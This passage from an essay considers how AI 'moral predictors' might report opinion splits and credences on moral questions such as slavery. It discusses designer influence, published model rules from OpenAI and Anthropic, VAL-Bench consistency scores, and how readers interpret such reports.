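A critic could object that the last two entries are not predictions. Anyone can poll another 100 Londoners to check the claim that 45 in 100 call slavery wrong, but no poll can check a credence of 0.95. Jiang and colleagues designed Delphi to describe opinion, and a designer who follows them might prefer to stop after the second entry.

Reporting only the figures is honest, and much better than outputting "this is an open question", which is not a prediction. But the figures still influence readers. In the MORALMOMENTS experiment, a chart with no arguments tripled the share of judgments that weakened. If a predictor influences readers in this way, its designers have some responsibility to explain what the figures do and don't support.

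This reply is a better argument for explaining the division than for giving a credence. Nobody has validated a system that estimates moral credences, and a confident number from a bad system could do more harm than a plain count. Until someone has, many predictors should mark the fourth and fifth entries "not assessed". Readers would then know that nobody has examined the reasons, whereas "open" would suggest that someone had examined them and found them inconclusive.

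### The influence of the people who build it

A company whose model gives the same verdict to millions of people could spread one mistake much further than a pamphleteer who was wrong about slavery in 1790, and whom other pamphleteers could answer.

Simulations by Sytsma and colleagues suggest how this could happen. In each, 1,000 people occasionally sampled one another's opinions. Those who thought the question had one right answer switched sides when they estimated that at least 70% disagreed with them, while relativists, who thought it had no universal answer, kept their opinion unless they saw near-unanimity. When everyone began by believing there was one right answer, the population quickly came to agree unless it started almost evenly divided. When everyone began as a relativist, populations with between 32% and 64% initially on one side never agreed within the simulation. The rules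 guarantee much of this result, and real people also respond to arguments. Still, a predictor that convinced users that a question had one right answer could push them towards the majority's view even if that view was wrong, while one that labelled every split "open" could help preserve a division that ought to end.

A predictor's makers still have influence when it avoids verdicts, because they choose whom to ask, which answers to allow and when to call a question contested. They may also have commercial reasons to hedge. In the experiments in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, participants saw moral relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and as more desirable company, though they saw objectivists as more morally serious. If users judge software as they judge people, a company that wants them to like its product has a reason to call questions open. If the predictor lists its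 reasons and credences, outsiders can at least find the step they reject.

AI companies already make such choices in the rules they publish for their models. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to give context and a range of perspectives on most moral questions without taking a side, except on violations of fundamental human rights. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balance where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and rejects false balance where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to respect basic values that most people share, such as opposition to exploitation. OpenAI's criterion depends on which rights are fundamental, and Anthropic's depends on who counts as reasonable and informed and on how widely people share a value. Under these rules, both companies' models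 can condemn slavery today. In 1790, the result would have depended largely on the judgment of the person applying them. France declared in 1789 that men are born free and equal in rights but did not abolish slavery in its colonies until 1794, and many planters considered themselves reasonable and well informed.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will take the same position each time. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask a model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. A second model scored how far the two answers agreed, and the paper reports these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

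| Model | Consistency score | Responses that refused to take a position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% |

A low score shows that a model argued for whichever side the prompt named. That may be a fault in an adviser, but the model could also just be following the prompt, which asked it to defend the stated view. A high score does not prove that a model's position is good. The scoring treats two refusals as full agreement, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100. A model that defended slavery for both prompts would also be perfectly consistent, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while holding values that many people reject.

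The proposed report must still at least be consistent. If a predictor gives a credence of 0.95 that slave-owning is wrong, it must not give 0.6 that slave-owning is permissible when a user reverses the question. Outsiders can test for consistency without agreeing on the right verdict.

If a company published its predictor's reasons and the predictor passed consistency tests, the company would be easier to criticise but would keep its influence. Few users would read the reasons, and the company would choose which ones to publish. Several competing predictors might help, although people could then choose the one that agreed with them, and a slaveholding planter could easily have found a sponsor for a predictor that defended slavery.

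### Whether readers will notice the distinctions

Most users want a short answer, and many would skip a report with five entries. Koehler's participants misjudged agreement among economists even though they had only a small table and two comments to read. A reader who glances at a longer report might remember that people disagree and forget the credence.

But his participants still took the figures into account, rating acclaimed films more than 30 points above mediocre ones even with the conflicting excerpts. A prominent summary may also help. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, a statement emphasising the broad consensus among experts reduced the weight that participants gave to people who deny climate change. The short version in the last row of the table, "Very probably wrong, though most of those asked disagreed", could serve as such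 a summary because it states the answer separately from the division of opinion.

The analogy is imperfect, because readers of the climate statement could defer to scientists, while no such authority backs a predictor's credence. Some readers will think that a machine should not tell them what is wrong, and may trust the poll and disregard the rest. Others will trust the credence far too much. Someone quoting the short version might also leave out its second half.

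Designers could measure these problems before releasing a predictor. They could randomly assign people to read one of four outputs about the same unfamiliar practice: the label share alone, "this is an open question", the short version or the full report. They would then ask separately how opinion divided, whether the question has a correct answer, whether anyone knows it, and how confident the reader is in her own verdict. Suppose that 40% of those who read "this is an open question" concluded that there was no correct answer, compared with 30% of those who read the full report. The designers would need about 350 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
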